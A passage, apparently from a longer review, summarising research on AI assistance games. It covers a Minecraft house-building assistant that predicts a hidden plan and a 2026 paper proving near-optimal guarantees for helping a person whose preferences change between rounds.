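Most early assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10^400. In their game, a version of Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan the assistant can't see, and each correct block earns both of them a point.

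PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, did badly at this. Early in training most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next action, and searched over possible actions to choose how to help. With a simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of PPO, and cut the person's building actions from 200 to 158.

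In a study with real players, participants rated the assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. With the assistant, players needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. When a player removed a block from a wall that was too high, the assistant worked out the right height and removed other blocks.

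The experiments also cast doubt on noisily rational user models. Two simulated players trained to maximise reward, one of them approximately noisily rational, predicted real players' actions much worse than models that imitated recorded play. Joystick movements are simpler than building a house, so the gap may be smaller for a robot arm, but the noisily rational model should still be tested against real users' joystick movements.

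The plan stayed the same throughout each house. Removing blocks from a wall would be the right response whether the player had always wanted a lower wall or had just changed their mind. But the assistant would go wrong if the player changed to a different house, because its training never included such a change. The monkey study showed a similar weakness in a system trained only on fixed targets.

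*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game with many rounds in which the person's preference can change. In each round, the person sees their current preference and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both see the reward. Over time, the two develop a convention, such as a push to the left meaning A, that works for whatever the person wants next. The assistant doesn't track a goal from round to round.

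The researchers compare the pair's total reward with that of the best fixed convention, chosen with hindsight. Their algorithms guarantee about 63% of it (1 − 1/e), minus a shortfall. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. The shortfall grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, roughly as T^(3/4), or as √T if the person and assistant agree on a code beforehand. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average shortfall after 10,000 rounds is 10% of the maximum reward per round without a code and 1% with one.

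These guarantees fit separate requests better than a single reach. They assume the assistant learns after every round how good its response was, whereas a robot arm may not get this feedback until the user has the cup. They also require the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins, so the assistant can't influence it.

In *NOPA* (2023), a model for home assistants, the probability of the person's next goal may depend on the helper's action. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning to help has fundamental limits when the user's preferences can react to earlier rounds. For example, a user may switch from the tea to the juice because the robot's arm drifted toward it.
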